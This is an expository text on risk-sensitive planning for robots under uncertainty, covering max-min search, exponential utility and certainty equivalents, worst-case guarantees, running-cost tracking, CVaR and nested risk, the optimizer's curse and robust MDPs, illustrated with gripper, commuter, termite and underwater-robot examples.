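W(s) = V(s) if s is final; otherwise the largest W(a | s) among the actions a

W(a | s) = the smallest of W(s₁), W(s₂), …, W(sₖ)

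It is as if the robot were playing a game against nature, and nature always picked the outcome that hurt it most.

The caution setting R has no effect on max-min search, which uses only the ranking of states. Raising V to the power 1 − R never changes that ranking. The designer therefore only has to rank the final states, without deciding whether one is twice as good as another or asking the user about gambles.

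In the earlier stacking problem, a retry could break the block (V = 0), so after a failure a max-min planner takes 0.5 instead of retrying. The worst-case value of stacking is also 0.5, because the first try might fail. The planner would therefore choose a shelf worth 0.51 over stacking, even though stacking ends at V = 1 in 72% of cases. It would make the same choice if stacking failed only once in a million tries.

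Max-min search can also fail to prefer a plan that offers a possible gain at no risk. In the slippery blocks world, every attempt to lift a block might fail, so no plan can guarantee more than the starting score of 19. Suppose the robot may stop at any time. If it tries to put block 5 on block 1, it either gains ten points or, after a failed lift or a drop, still has 19. The worst case is the same as for doing nothing, so the planner rates the two plans equally. A rule against dominated plans, like the one that Aminof and colleagues use for goals, would break this tie in favour of trying. It would not help with the shelf, where stacking might turn out slightly worse.

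Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, credit worst-case methods with great success in aerospace. They consider these methods suitable when the designer can say with enough confidence how bad the disturbances can get, these limits don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting plan is not too cautious to use. The slippery blocks world meets the first two conditions, because its list of outcomes is short and fixed, but not the third.

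### From risk aversion to the worst case

Pimentel and Brem's planner never becomes a worst-case planner, because R stays below 1. With the cautious form of exponential utility, U = −γ^(−c) for a total cost c, a designer can go all the way by moving γ from 1 towards 0. A plan's certainty equivalent, expressed as a cost, is

CE = ln(p₁γ^(−c₁) + … + pₙγ^(−cₙ)) / ln(1/γ)

Let c_w be the highest cost the plan could have, and p_w its probability. The sum in brackets is at least p_w γ^(−c_w), because that is one of its terms. It is at most γ^(−c_w), because no outcome costs more. Taking logarithms gives

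c_w − ln(1/p_w) / ln(1/γ) ≤ CE ≤ c_w

As γ approaches 0, ln(1/γ) grows without limit and the gap closes, so the planner ranks plans by their highest possible cost. Koenig and Simmons describe max-min search as this extreme case of risk aversion. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Coraluppi and Marcus later connected the two criteria for Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

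The inequality also shows how fast this happens. When γ has fallen to p_w, the gap is at most 1. Take an action that costs 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs 1:

| γ | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| approaching 1 | approaching 1.09 (the average) |
| 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.61 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.00 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 10 (the worst case) |

For plans with a highest possible cost, worst-case planning looks like one extreme of a scale set by γ, and a user who wants most of its safety could choose a small γ. The derivation does not cover a plan that retries until it succeeds, because the cost of such a plan has no upper limit.

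### A planner too cautious to compare grippers

Koenig and Simmons show the problem with the task of stacking one block on another. Each try costs 1 and fails with probability p, and the robot keeps trying until it succeeds. It fails exactly i times before succeeding with probability pⁱ(1 − p), at a total cost of i + 1, so

EU = −(1 − p)γ^(−1) − p(1 − p)γ^(−2) − p²(1 − p)γ^(−3) − …

Each term is p/γ times the one before. If p is less than γ, the terms shrink and the sum is

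EU = −(1 − p) / (γ − p)

If p is at least γ, the terms don't shrink and the expected utility is minus infinity. With γ = 0.5, for example, each further failure doubles the loss of utility, so the expected utility is finite only if each try fails less than half the time.

| Chance that a try fails | Average cost | Certainty equivalent at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
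| 0.49 | 1.96 | 5.67 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | infinite |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | infinite |

A gripper that fails half the time is better than one that fails nine times in ten, but this planner can't choose between them because it scores both minus infinity, the same as a gripper that never works. A planner that minimises the average cost would prefer the first. Max-min search would do even worse than exponential utility. Any gripper that can fail might fail forever, so even the one with p = 0.28 has an infinite worst-case cost. A strong cyclic planner would accept every gripper that sometimes works, but couldn't rank them.

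A program can also get this wrong without showing any sign of trouble. The usual way to evaluate a loop is to write an equation for its value u and solve it:

u = (p/γ)u − (1 − p)/γ

For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the solution is u = 0.25, which can't be right because all the utilities are negative. A program that used this solution would rank this gripper above one that never fails, which has a utility of −2. Koenig and Simmons warn that planning methods can return such plans as optimal. The faulty loops are easy to recognise because the rewritten "probability" of repeating the loop, p/γ, is greater than 1. A designer can avoid the error by choosing the calculation's starting values more carefully or by extending the algorithm slightly.

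The divergence doesn't always matter. In Koenig and Simmons's larger blocks problem, the values of the three plans that rely on moving blocks fall to minus infinity once γ is below 0.9, but the six-minute painting plan keeps a finite value and is the best at every risk-averse setting. The divergence becomes a problem when every route to the goal includes a loop of this kind.

One remedy is to limit the number of tries. Suppose a person can place the block at a cost of 5, and the robot must call the person after three failures. Every plan now has a maximum cost, so every certainty equivalent is finite. At γ = 0.5, the certainty equivalents are 3.06 for the gripper with p = 0.28, 5.13 for p = 0.5 and 7.55 for p = 0.9. The planner can therefore rank the grippers again. It would use the first one, but if it had only one of the others, it would call the person immediately.

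The limit removes the infinities, but the planner still behaves oddly when p is at least γ. Suppose p and γ are both 0.5 and the person costs k instead of 5. Calling at once has a utility of −2ᵏ. Trying once and then calling if that fails has an expected utility of −(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2ᵏ⁺¹) = −(2ᵏ + 1), which is always slightly worse. The planner would therefore accept a certain cost of 1,000 to avoid a single try that costs 1 and works half the time. This preference and the more visible infinite loop both result from a setting that is too cautious for the designer's unit of cost.

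Designers can therefore check that γᵈ is greater than the chance of failure for any action they would want the robot to retry, where d is the cost of each try. Pimentel and Brem's planner can't diverge in this way, because its plans have a fixed number of steps and its utilities run from 0 to 1.

### Adding a guarantee to expected utility

The user can state the guarantee separately instead of making the utility function more and more cautious. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a commuter who has to be at work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but might take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling takes 45 minutes. The commuter can also try for a train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This takes about 37.6 minutes on average and never more than 59.

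A planner that minimises the average time chooses the car. A max-min planner chooses the bicycle, because the train plan could end with the same ride after a wasted trip to the station. Bruyère and colleagues' planner first rules out every plan that could take an hour or more, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest average time, which is the train plan. Under this plan, the commuter can keep trying for a train, up to a limit set by the deadline. The commuter has to keep track of the time because the right action at the station depends on how many trains have already been late.

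Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, had already combined the two ideas in a more general form that allows curved utility functions. The user chooses a utility function U for the total reward w and a floor L that the reward must always exceed. (For a commuter, w would be minus the travel time.) The planner then uses

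Uₑ(w) = −∞ if w ≤ L, and U(w) if w > L

Any plan with even a tiny chance of ending at or below L has an expected utility of minus infinity. If at least one plan always stays above L, maximising expected Uₑ therefore selects the best plan that does. The infinity is deliberate here and applies only to plans the user wants to exclude.

The planner first uses max-min search to work out the most future reward it can guarantee from each state. It then searches forward, recording the reward so far along with the state, and drops any branch where the reward so far plus the guaranteed future reward is no more than L. It chooses among the remaining actions by expected utility as usual. In the gripper example, if the total cost must stay below 9 and the person costs 5, the planner can allow up to three tries, and it uses the utility function to decide whether to make them.

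Ermon and colleagues show that the best plan never needs to randomise and needs to track only one thing about the past, the total reward so far. A planner with a curved utility function generally has to track this total anyway, so adding the floor doesn't increase the problem's complexity. It can also speed up the search because the planner drops more branches.

They tested the method on the road network of San Joaquin County in California, with 18,263 junctions and 23,874 road segments, using invented distributions for the travel times. For one pair of places, the floor improved the worst case without changing the average travel time, but for another pair it also made the average longer. Two trips are too few to show how often the worst case can be improved without increasing the average.

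Another trip had a soft deadline. Arriving within 3,100 units of time earned full credit, the credit fell to zero at 3,300, and the trip always had to take less than 3,843. The resulting plan was much more likely to meet the deadline than the plan with the lowest average time. It also produced a cluster of arrivals at around 3,800, because once the traveller could no longer arrive before 3,300, all arrival times under 3,843 had the same utility.

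Like any worst-case planner, this method provides a guarantee only if the list of outcomes is complete. It also provides a sensible way to choose among the safe plans. The method is also useful for someone who likes Pimentel and Brem's approach. In an earlier example, their planner refused a 10% chance of the worst state only when R was above about 0.954. With a floor just above that state, the user could rule out the state and leave R at a moderate setting for everything else.

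But the method doesn't fully satisfy expected utility theory. Ermon and colleagues note that it violates the axiom of continuity. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is below the floor, no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of C makes the gamble infinitely bad. The planner still ignores how unlikely such an outcome is, so the commuter would have to give up the car even if traffic that heavy occurred once in a thousand years.

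The choice of floor can therefore matter a lot. Among the three rover plans from the start, a floor of V = 0.3 excludes pressing on but keeps the plan of turning back if the slope slips, which has the highest average. A floor of 0.45 excludes that plan too and leaves only the near rock. With a floor of 0.6, no plan is acceptable, so all three score minus infinity and the planner can't identify the least bad one. Running max-min search first would give the user the highest floor that any plan can meet.

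In *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, Gaba and Guha (2025) maximise an average while guaranteeing that the result stays above a threshold in every possible case, with probability 1, or with at least some probability that the user chooses. The first two guarantees differ when a robot retries until it succeeds, because it will succeed with probability 1 but an endless run of failures is still possible. The third lets the user ignore sufficiently rare disasters, although the best plan may then have to choose some actions at random.

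Gaba and Guha study systems that run indefinitely and must perform well over every short period. Their example is a power plant that must supply 10 megawatts on average. It could meet this target by producing 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing otherwise, so they require a good average within each window of time. For this kind of objective, adding any of the three guarantees leaves the problem in the same complexity class as maximising the average alone. Bruyère and colleagues found that guarantees make the problem harder when the aim is to reach a destination, as in the commuter's case.

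*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) combines two of these senses. The system must meet one threshold in every case and another with probability 1. It can then have a modest guarantee that always holds and a more demanding one that can fail only if bad luck never ends. Neither paper uses a curved utility function, so above their thresholds these planners have no caution setting like R.

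Machine learning researchers also use Ermon and colleagues' device. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues in which the program tracks how much of a safety budget is left and receives a reward of minus infinity once it has overspent. The 2026 method also tracks the budget but uses a bounded penalty. Its designers can therefore prove limits on how much reward the program loses and how far it breaks the constraint while learning, instead of guaranteeing that it never breaks the constraint.

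## What changes when costs build up along the way?

Pimentel and Brem's planner assigns utility only to the state where a plan ends, so costs along the way make no difference. In many tasks, though, driving uses fuel, retries take time, and the user cares about the total. A risk-neutral planner can handle this easily by adding the cost of each action to the average cost of everything that follows. A planner with a curved utility function has to apply it to the total cost, so the best action in a given state can depend on the cost the robot has already built up.

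### The best action can depend on past costs

Koenig and Simmons show this with a risk-seeking user whose utility for a total cost of c is −√c. (They write costs as negative rewards, so their formula is u(c) = −√(−c).) The robot has to choose between a certain further cost of 0.48 and a gamble that adds either 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability. Before this choice, it may have already incurred a cost of either 0.10 or 1.00. In the first case, the sure option brings the total to 0.58, with a utility of −√0.58, and the gamble brings it to 0.20 or 1.10.

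| Already spent | Sure cost of 0.48 | Even chance of 0.10 or 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | **−0.748** |
| 1.00 | **−1.217** | −1.232 |

The gamble costs more on average (0.55), so only a user who likes risk would take it. The square root curve gets straighter as the total cost grows, so this user likes risk less and stops preferring the gamble once the total reaches about 0.24.

A planner that works backwards reaches this choice before the robot's earlier costs are known, so it can't determine which option is better. Converting each cost into a utility separately and adding the utilities doesn't solve the problem. The planner would compare −√0.48 = −0.693 with the gamble's average of −0.658, and would choose the gamble even if the robot's earlier costs came to 1.00.

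Pimentel and Brem's cautious functions have the same difficulty. Suppose V is the share of a robot's battery left at the end, and R = 0.5, so U = √V. The robot can climb a ramp, which uses 0.15 of the battery, or try a lift that works half the time. The lift uses nothing if it works, but if it fails, the robot must take a detour that uses 0.28. With 0.64 of the battery left, the two options tie, because √0.49 = 0.7 and (√0.64 + √0.36)/2 = 0.7. The robot should try the lift if it has more than that left, and take the ramp if it has less.

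### Carrying the running total

The most direct remedy is to add the running total to the state, as Poole does when he includes the resources a robot has left. Reaching the same place with different amounts of fuel then leads to different states, and ordinary backing-up is exact for any utility function.

Pimentel and Brem's program would need only a small change. It follows every path separately, so it could pass the running total down along with the state and apply the utility function at the end. The tree would stay the same size, but the plan would have to give an action for each combination of state, depth and total.

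Including the total cost in the state adds more work for planners that merge paths leading to the same state. In Koenig and Simmons's blocks world, which has 162 states, such a planner with six steps has at most 162 × 6 = 972 choices to make. Once the total is part of the state, paths merge only if their totals also match. Every action there takes one minute or three, so few totals are possible, and the number of choices rises only to 3,402. With finely measured costs, almost every path may have its own total, and Koenig and Simmons warn that the work can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

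Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, plan without including the running total in the state. The goal is for a robot to finish above a given score. They prepare several plans with different attitudes to risk and simulate each one to estimate the range of future scores from every state. At each step, the robot checks its score so far and follows whichever plan now has the best chance of passing the threshold, much as a losing hockey team replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This takes much less computation than planning with the total in the state, but it may miss the best plan, because each estimate assumes the robot will follow the same plan to the end.

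### Exponential utility makes the total cancel

With exponential utility, the planner can ignore the total. Take the cautious form, U = −γ^(−c) with γ below 1. If the robot has spent s and an option will cost a further random amount C, then

E[−γ^(−(s+C))] = γ^(−s) × E[−γ^(−C)]

The factor γ^(−s) is positive and the same for every option, so it can't change which option is best.

The same argument works for a risk-seeking user, whose utility function has no minus sign. With γ = 4, if the robot has spent nothing, the sure 0.48 in Koenig and Simmons's example has a utility of 0.514 and the gamble has a utility of 0.560. After the robot has spent 1.00, both utilities are a quarter as large, so the gamble's is still higher.

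The planner can therefore work backwards over the original states. It gives every final state a value of −1 and uses

EU(s) = the largest, over the actions a, of P₁γ^(−c₁)EU(s₁) + … + Pₖγ^(−cₖ)EU(sₖ)

where cᵢ is the cost of the action when outcome i occurs. Koenig and Simmons credit this use of exponential utility to Howard and Matheson, who applied it to Markov decision processes in 1972. Howard and Matheson called the underlying condition the delta property: adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Only linear and exponential functions have it.

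Recent papers usually work with the certainty equivalent itself, under the name *entropic risk measure*. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, write it for a total reward X as

ρ(X) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βX)]

Here β = −ln γ, so a larger β means more caution. Some researchers reverse the sign. For a normally distributed total, ρ is the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The measure can also be read as distrust of the model's probabilities.

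This convenience requires that the user's caution not depend on wealth. Someone who would pay at most $10 to avoid a given gamble when poor must have the same limit when rich.

The cancellation also requires that costs be added without discounting. Many planners discount later costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by dᵗ for some d below 1. From step t onwards, the robot then behaves as if its β were βdᵗ. With d = 0.9, its effective caution after ten steps is 35% of its initial level. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) points out that a planner can allow for this, but the best action then depends on the step number as well as the state.

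In some tasks, no sum of costs describes what the user wants. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that should divide its time evenly between three rooms but might break down on the way to the third. The value of another visit to a room depends on the robot's earlier visits, so the robot has to remember where it has been, even with entropic risk.

### Letting wealth change the choice once

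A compromise is a utility function that lets wealth affect choices in a simple way. Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, use the *one-switch* function

U(w) = w − Dγ^w, with D > 0 and 0 < γ < 1

where w is the user's final wealth. It describes someone who is always risk-averse but becomes nearly risk-neutral when very rich. If the user starts with wealth w and two options A and B add random amounts X_A and X_B, the difference in their expected utilities is

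E[X_A] − E[X_B] + Dγ^w × (E[γ^(X_B)] − E[γ^(X_A)])

As w grows, the last term shrinks steadily towards zero without changing sign. The difference as a whole can therefore change sign only once.

Liu and Koenig describe a game-show contestant who can leave with $500,000 or guess between two answers. A right guess wins $1,000,000 and a wrong one $32,000, so guessing averages $16,000 more than leaving. With γ = 0.999999 and D = 1,000,000, the advantage of leaving in expected utility is −16,000 + 61,700 × γ^w, where w is the contestant's existing wealth. A contestant with less than about $1.35 million should therefore leave, and a richer one should guess.

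The second example is a sequence of decisions. The owner of a termite-infested house can treat it themselves for $100, which works 25% of the time, or hire a professional for $1,000, which works 95% of the time. Swapping the house for a termite-free one costs $10,000 and always works. The owner starts with nothing and has the utility function w − 10⁻⁹ × 0.997^w.

A plan that ignores past spending has to repeat the same action until it works. For this owner, repeating either the $100 treatment or professional visits indefinitely has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the best such plan is to swap houses at once, with a utility of −21,179. Trying the $100 treatment twice before swapping has an expected utility of −17,193, but the owner has to keep count of the attempts. The best plan is to use the cheap treatment until the bill exceeds about $316, then hire professionals until it exceeds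 about $1,482, and then swap. This plan allows up to four treatments and two professional visits. Its expected utility is about −12,600, and the chance of having to swap is 0.08%.

To find such plans exactly, Liu and Koenig start from very low wealth, where the exponential term is so large that a plan based on the state alone is best. Their algorithm then works upwards and calculates each wealth level at which a state's best action changes. There are finitely many of these levels, so the planner stores a few ranges of wealth for each state instead of every possible total. Liu and Koenig describe an earlier method in *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions*. It repeatedly improves functions that give a state's value at each level of wealth, but it usually finds only approximate values.

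In a blocks world with 162 states, the exact method took about 0.45 seconds and the earlier one 1.45, though Liu and Koenig note that the exact method can also be slower. The robot could pass through five states on its way to the goal, and its total cost so far affected its choice in only one of them. In that state, it moved a block if the total was 1 or 2 and painted one if the total was 3. The user has to set two numbers, D and γ, and the robot still has to track its total cost.

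### Why other functions need the total

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade proved that the mean and exponential utility are the only measures for which backing up over the original states always finds the best plan. This holds even for planners that store the full probability distribution of the future total for every action and, at each state, keep the action whose distribution scores highest on some measure.

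The theorem assumes that the number of steps is finite, later rewards are not discounted, the method has to work for every Markov decision process, and the measure is continuous, meaning that a small change in a distribution changes its score only slightly. Under these conditions, the measure must rank distributions in the same way as the mean or some exponential utility function.

The proof starts from the two operations in a backward step. The planner averages over next states, so if gamble X scores higher than gamble Y, mixing each with the same third gamble must not reverse their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous measure with this property ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The planner also adds the reward it has just received, so adding a fixed amount to both gambles must not reverse their order either. Only linear and exponential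 utility functions satisfy this second condition. The square root does not, which is why the robot with the lift switches its choice at 0.64.

The theorem does not cover quantiles, such as the profit a shop will exceed 90% of the time, because they are not continuous. But they fail the mixing test, so backing-up can fail for them too. A planner can still work backwards to evaluate a fixed plan by some other measures, including the variance of its total, but it can't reliably choose the plan that way.

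The theorem does not rule out including the running total in the state, and particular problems may allow other utility functions. For instance, any utility function works when only the final state has a value, so the theorem does not undermine Pimentel and Brem's algorithm.

### Judging risk once or at every step

Many users find it easier to state their caution as a limit on bad outcomes than as a utility function. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares the total returns of two plans. The protected plan returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, while the unprotected plan returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The unprotected plan has the higher mean (26 against 18.7), but in the worst tenth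 of cases it averages −100, against 7 for the protected plan.

A planner can apply such a risk measure once, to the distribution of the total cost as seen from the start. It can instead apply the measure at every step, to the cost of that step plus the measured risk of what follows. This second approach is called *nested* or recursive.

An invented example shows how they differ. A robot's first action has an even chance of finishing the task at no cost. Otherwise it costs 10, and the robot must choose between a certain further cost of 4 and a gamble with an even chance of adding 0 or 7. The user wants the lowest average cost over the worst half of cases. Viewed from the start, the worst half is exactly the cases where the first action fails. Their average cost is 14 if the robot takes the certain cost and 13.5 if it gambles, so the best plan is to gamble.

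But if the first action fails and the robot applies the same measure to what remains, the worst half of the gamble now costs 7, so the robot prefers the sure cost of 4. Including the 10 already incurred doesn't change this preference, because it adds the same amount to both options.

Applying the measure once therefore gives the best plan by the user's original standard, but the robot may later have to stick to a choice that is no longer best by that standard. A nested planner takes the sure 4 and never has a reason to switch, but its plan scores 14 by the original standard, compared with 13.5 for the best plan.

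Maximising the expected utility of the total cost avoids this conflict if the robot keeps track of its cost so far. Otherwise, it may abandon its plan. With the square-root function, for example, the plan after reaching a cost of 1.00 is to take the sure cost, but a robot that started counting again from zero would gamble. Undiscounted exponential utility avoids the conflict without tracking past costs, because judging risk once gives the same answer as judging it at every step.

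For other measures, the nested approach can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose each of ten steps costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The worst half of the totals averages about 62. A nested planner counts only the worse outcome at each step, so it calculates 100. It would accept a certain cost of 80 to avoid a task that costs 50 on average.

According to Mortensen and Talebi, a planner that evaluates only the total cost may let a robot enter a dangerous state if the risk of the whole journey stays acceptable. A nested planner discourages this at every step, which may be what a safety engineer wants or may be too conservative.

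Mortensen and Talebi also studied how many samples it takes to learn a cautious plan when the probabilities are unknown. With nested entropic risk and a discount factor d, they proved that the number needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as e^(β/(1−d)). With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000 for d = 0.9 and about 485 million for d = 0.95. Without risk aversion, the number of samples grows only with the cube of 1/(1−d). Very cautious settings may therefore be impractical for long tasks if the planner must learn the probabilities by trial.

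### Using exponential plans for other goals

Exponential utility is easy to compute, but its setting, β, is hard to choose. A planner can therefore compute the best plan for every β and let the user compare the results. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) do this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that only finitely many plans are ever best as β varies, and that each generally differs from the next in one action, in one state at one step. Their algorithm calculates how far β can move before the best plan might change, then skips ahead by that amount. In one test, this took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than checking a fine grid of β values.

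They tested the method on a shop that can hold ten items and orders stock over ten periods with uncertain demand. There were 20 different exponential plans. From these they picked the one least likely to end with a profit at or below some threshold, which they set as a share of the best possible average profit. The table gives the failures per million runs:

| Planner | Threshold at 25% | Threshold at 50% |
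|---|---|---|
| Nested measure | 1,540 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk-neutral | 111 | 5,730 |
| Best of the exponential plans | 12.6 | 3,260 |
| Tracks the running total | 0.6 | 785 |

The nested planner did worse than one that ignored risk, and at the higher threshold its plan always failed. The best exponential plan cut the risk-neutral planner's failures by a factor of about nine at the lower threshold, with little extra computation. But tracking the total cut them by a further factor of 20, because the shop could change its orders based on the profit it had already made. According to Marthe and colleagues, this advantage can almost disappear in tasks where rewards are rare and the main aim is to reach a goal.

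Mirzanejad and colleagues instead search directly for a plan that does well on CVaR or a related measure of total return. Their planner sorts the possible returns from best to worst, divides them into slices of equal probability, and works backwards with the average of each slice. Because this is an approximation, it then calculates the distribution of the resulting plan's total return, with a known limit on rounding error. It repeats the process with finer slices, keeps a new plan only if it scores better, and reports how far the best plan found could be from the optimum. The user can use this bound, which approximate methods often lack, to decide when to stop.

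### Safer routes for an underwater robot

In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) used Koenig and Simmons's exponential utility to plan inspections of underwater fuel tanks. They drew values of γ at random between 0.4 and 1, generated a plan for each, and filled in the detailed routes. The planning model left out currents and sensor noise, so they ran each plan ten times in a physics simulator, with small random changes to the position of one tank.

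The shortest route was 25 metres long and took 293 seconds on average, with a variance of 1.92. A detour past a second large tank was 34 metres long but took only a second more on average, with a variance of 0.02. The robot has to slow down near the tanks, so a longer route through open water can take almost the same time. Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues preferred the longer route because its time was more predictable.

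The paper's printed formula for adjusting the probabilities puts a minus sign on every step, although the utility of a whole path should have only one. If the program used the same formula, it may not have found the best plan for each γ. That would not affect the comparison of the two routes, because the simulator measured them separately.

The variances correspond to standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.14 seconds, a small difference on a five-minute mission. If the times are normally distributed, an exponential planner that counts only seconds would choose the longer route only if β were above about 1.05. A user that cautious would accept a certain delay of nine seconds to avoid a 50% chance of a ten-second delay. A better reason to take the longer route is that it avoids a narrow gap where the robot could hit a tank, but the published comparison of the routes gives only times, not collision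 rates.

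## What happens when the probabilities are wrong?

Designers usually estimate a planner's probabilities from a limited number of trials, or guess them. Pimentel and Brem tested their finished plans on hands that were better or worse than the planner had assumed. But wrong probabilities also affect which plan the planner chooses, and they tend to make the chosen plan look better than it is.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

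Suppose a designer tries three grippers ten times each and gives the planner the observed success rates. All three actually work 72% of the time, but at least one will usually do better than that by chance. The highest observed rate averages 84%, so a planner that picks the gripper with the highest rate will overestimate its success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. This bias comes from picking the highest rate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

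Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth 0, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. A conditional planner takes a maximum at every state, so this bias can enter at many points and be passed up the tree.

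*On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that unbiased probabilities can give a biased value even when the planner is not choosing between plans. Take a plan that needs two successes in a row from one of these grippers. If the designer estimates the gripper's success rate from ten tries, the planner's estimate of the plan's chance of success averages 0.539, while the true chance is 0.518. For a plan that needs only one success and allows a retry, the planner's estimate averages 0.901, while the true chance is 0.922. The estimate for a fixed plan can therefore be too high or too low on average, but choosing between plans favours those that are overestimated.

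Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 of which had calculated the gains with an estimated model. They then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still gave an estimated gain in employment of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range of published studies. They also show that checking the plan with a second model, trained on separate data, may not help, because both models can share the same systematic error. The published gains may still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams that had published them established that there were gains, using a method that does not rely on a predictive model.

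Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. If the designer already believes that such grippers work about 72% of the time, and gives this belief the weight of 20 earlier trials, an observed rate of 84% in ten trials becomes 76%. This removes two thirds of the excess, but it requires a sensible starting belief.

### Planning for a set of models

A robust MDP, with its set of possible models, deals with the problem differently. The planner looks for the plan π with the best worst case:

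the largest, over plans π, of the smallest, over models P in the set, of E_P[return of π]

Grand-Clément dates the idea to 1973, but research became active only in the mid-2000s. In *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation* (1996), Cozman and Krotkov used sets of probability distributions to plan for a robot that identifies materials by sound. They found that this could be faster than ordinary Bayesian planning.

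The worst case here is over probabilities, not outcomes. A max-min planner assumes that stacking will fail if it can. A robust planner that knows only that stacking works with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 assumes 0.6, and still averages over success and failure. Pimentel and Brem's calculation needs one change:

EU(a | s) = the smallest value of P₁ × EU(s₁) + … + Pₖ × EU(sₖ) that the set allows

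When the designer gives a range for each probability, this smallest value is easy to find. In *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, Buffet and Aberdeen (2004) first give every outcome its minimum probability. They then assign the remaining probability to the worst outcome, up to its maximum, then to the next worst, and so on until none is left.

In the earlier stacking problem, a robot that has failed once can settle for V = 0.5 or retry for V = 0.8, with V = 0 if it fails again. If the retry succeeds with probability p, a risk-neutral planner should retry only if 0.8p > 0.5, so p must be above 0.625. If the estimate of 0.72 comes from 100 trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.81, and the robust planner retries. If it comes from 25 trials, the interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.90, and the robust planner settles. The robust planner therefore becomes less cautious as evidence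 accumulates. The planner with R = 0.5 settles in both cases, because R does not depend on the amount of evidence.

The set also provides a probabilistic guarantee. As Grand-Clément points out, if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, there is at least a 95% chance that the plan's true average return will be no lower than its computed worst case.

Buffet and Aberdeen show a drawback of this protection with a small example. A robot can reach its goal by repeating either of two actions until it works. The first costs 1 per try and works with probability 0.3. The second costs 0.9 for a failure and 0.8 for a success, but the robot's designer knows only that it works with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5.

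| True chance that the doubtful action works | Average cost of repeating it | Average cost of repeating the known action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 3.33 |
| 0.3 | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 3.33 |

A planner that uses the midpoint, 0.3, chooses the doubtful action. The robust planner chooses the known one, which is 0.43 worse if the midpoint is right but 5.57 better in the worst case.

### When errors are linked

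The backward calculation picks the worst probabilities separately at each state. This is correct only if the set of possible probabilities is *rectangular*, meaning that the possible errors in one state do not depend on the errors in another. Grand-Clément shows that if an imaginary opponent chose the probabilities from a rectangular set, it would face its own MDP, in which its actions are those choices. It could then minimise at each state separately, just as the planner maximises. For these methods to find the best plan, the set should also be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible models is also possible.

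One of Grand-Clément's examples, slightly simplified, shows what goes wrong when errors are linked. A robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room it earns 1 − p on average. In the second it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that averages 2p − 1. The same unknown p, which may be anything from 0 to 1, applies to both rooms. If the robot gambles half the time, its overall average is

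½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. A high p hurts the robot in the first room but helps it in the second, so the two effects cancel. A planner that treats the errors as independent assumes the worst in each room: 0 in the first and −1 for the gamble in the second. It therefore never gambles and can guarantee only 0.

The example also shows why the backward calculation fails for linked errors. If the robot were certain to start in the second room, it should never gamble, because p might be 0. The right action in that room therefore depends on what might have happened elsewhere. For sets with such links, even finding the worst case of one fixed plan can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

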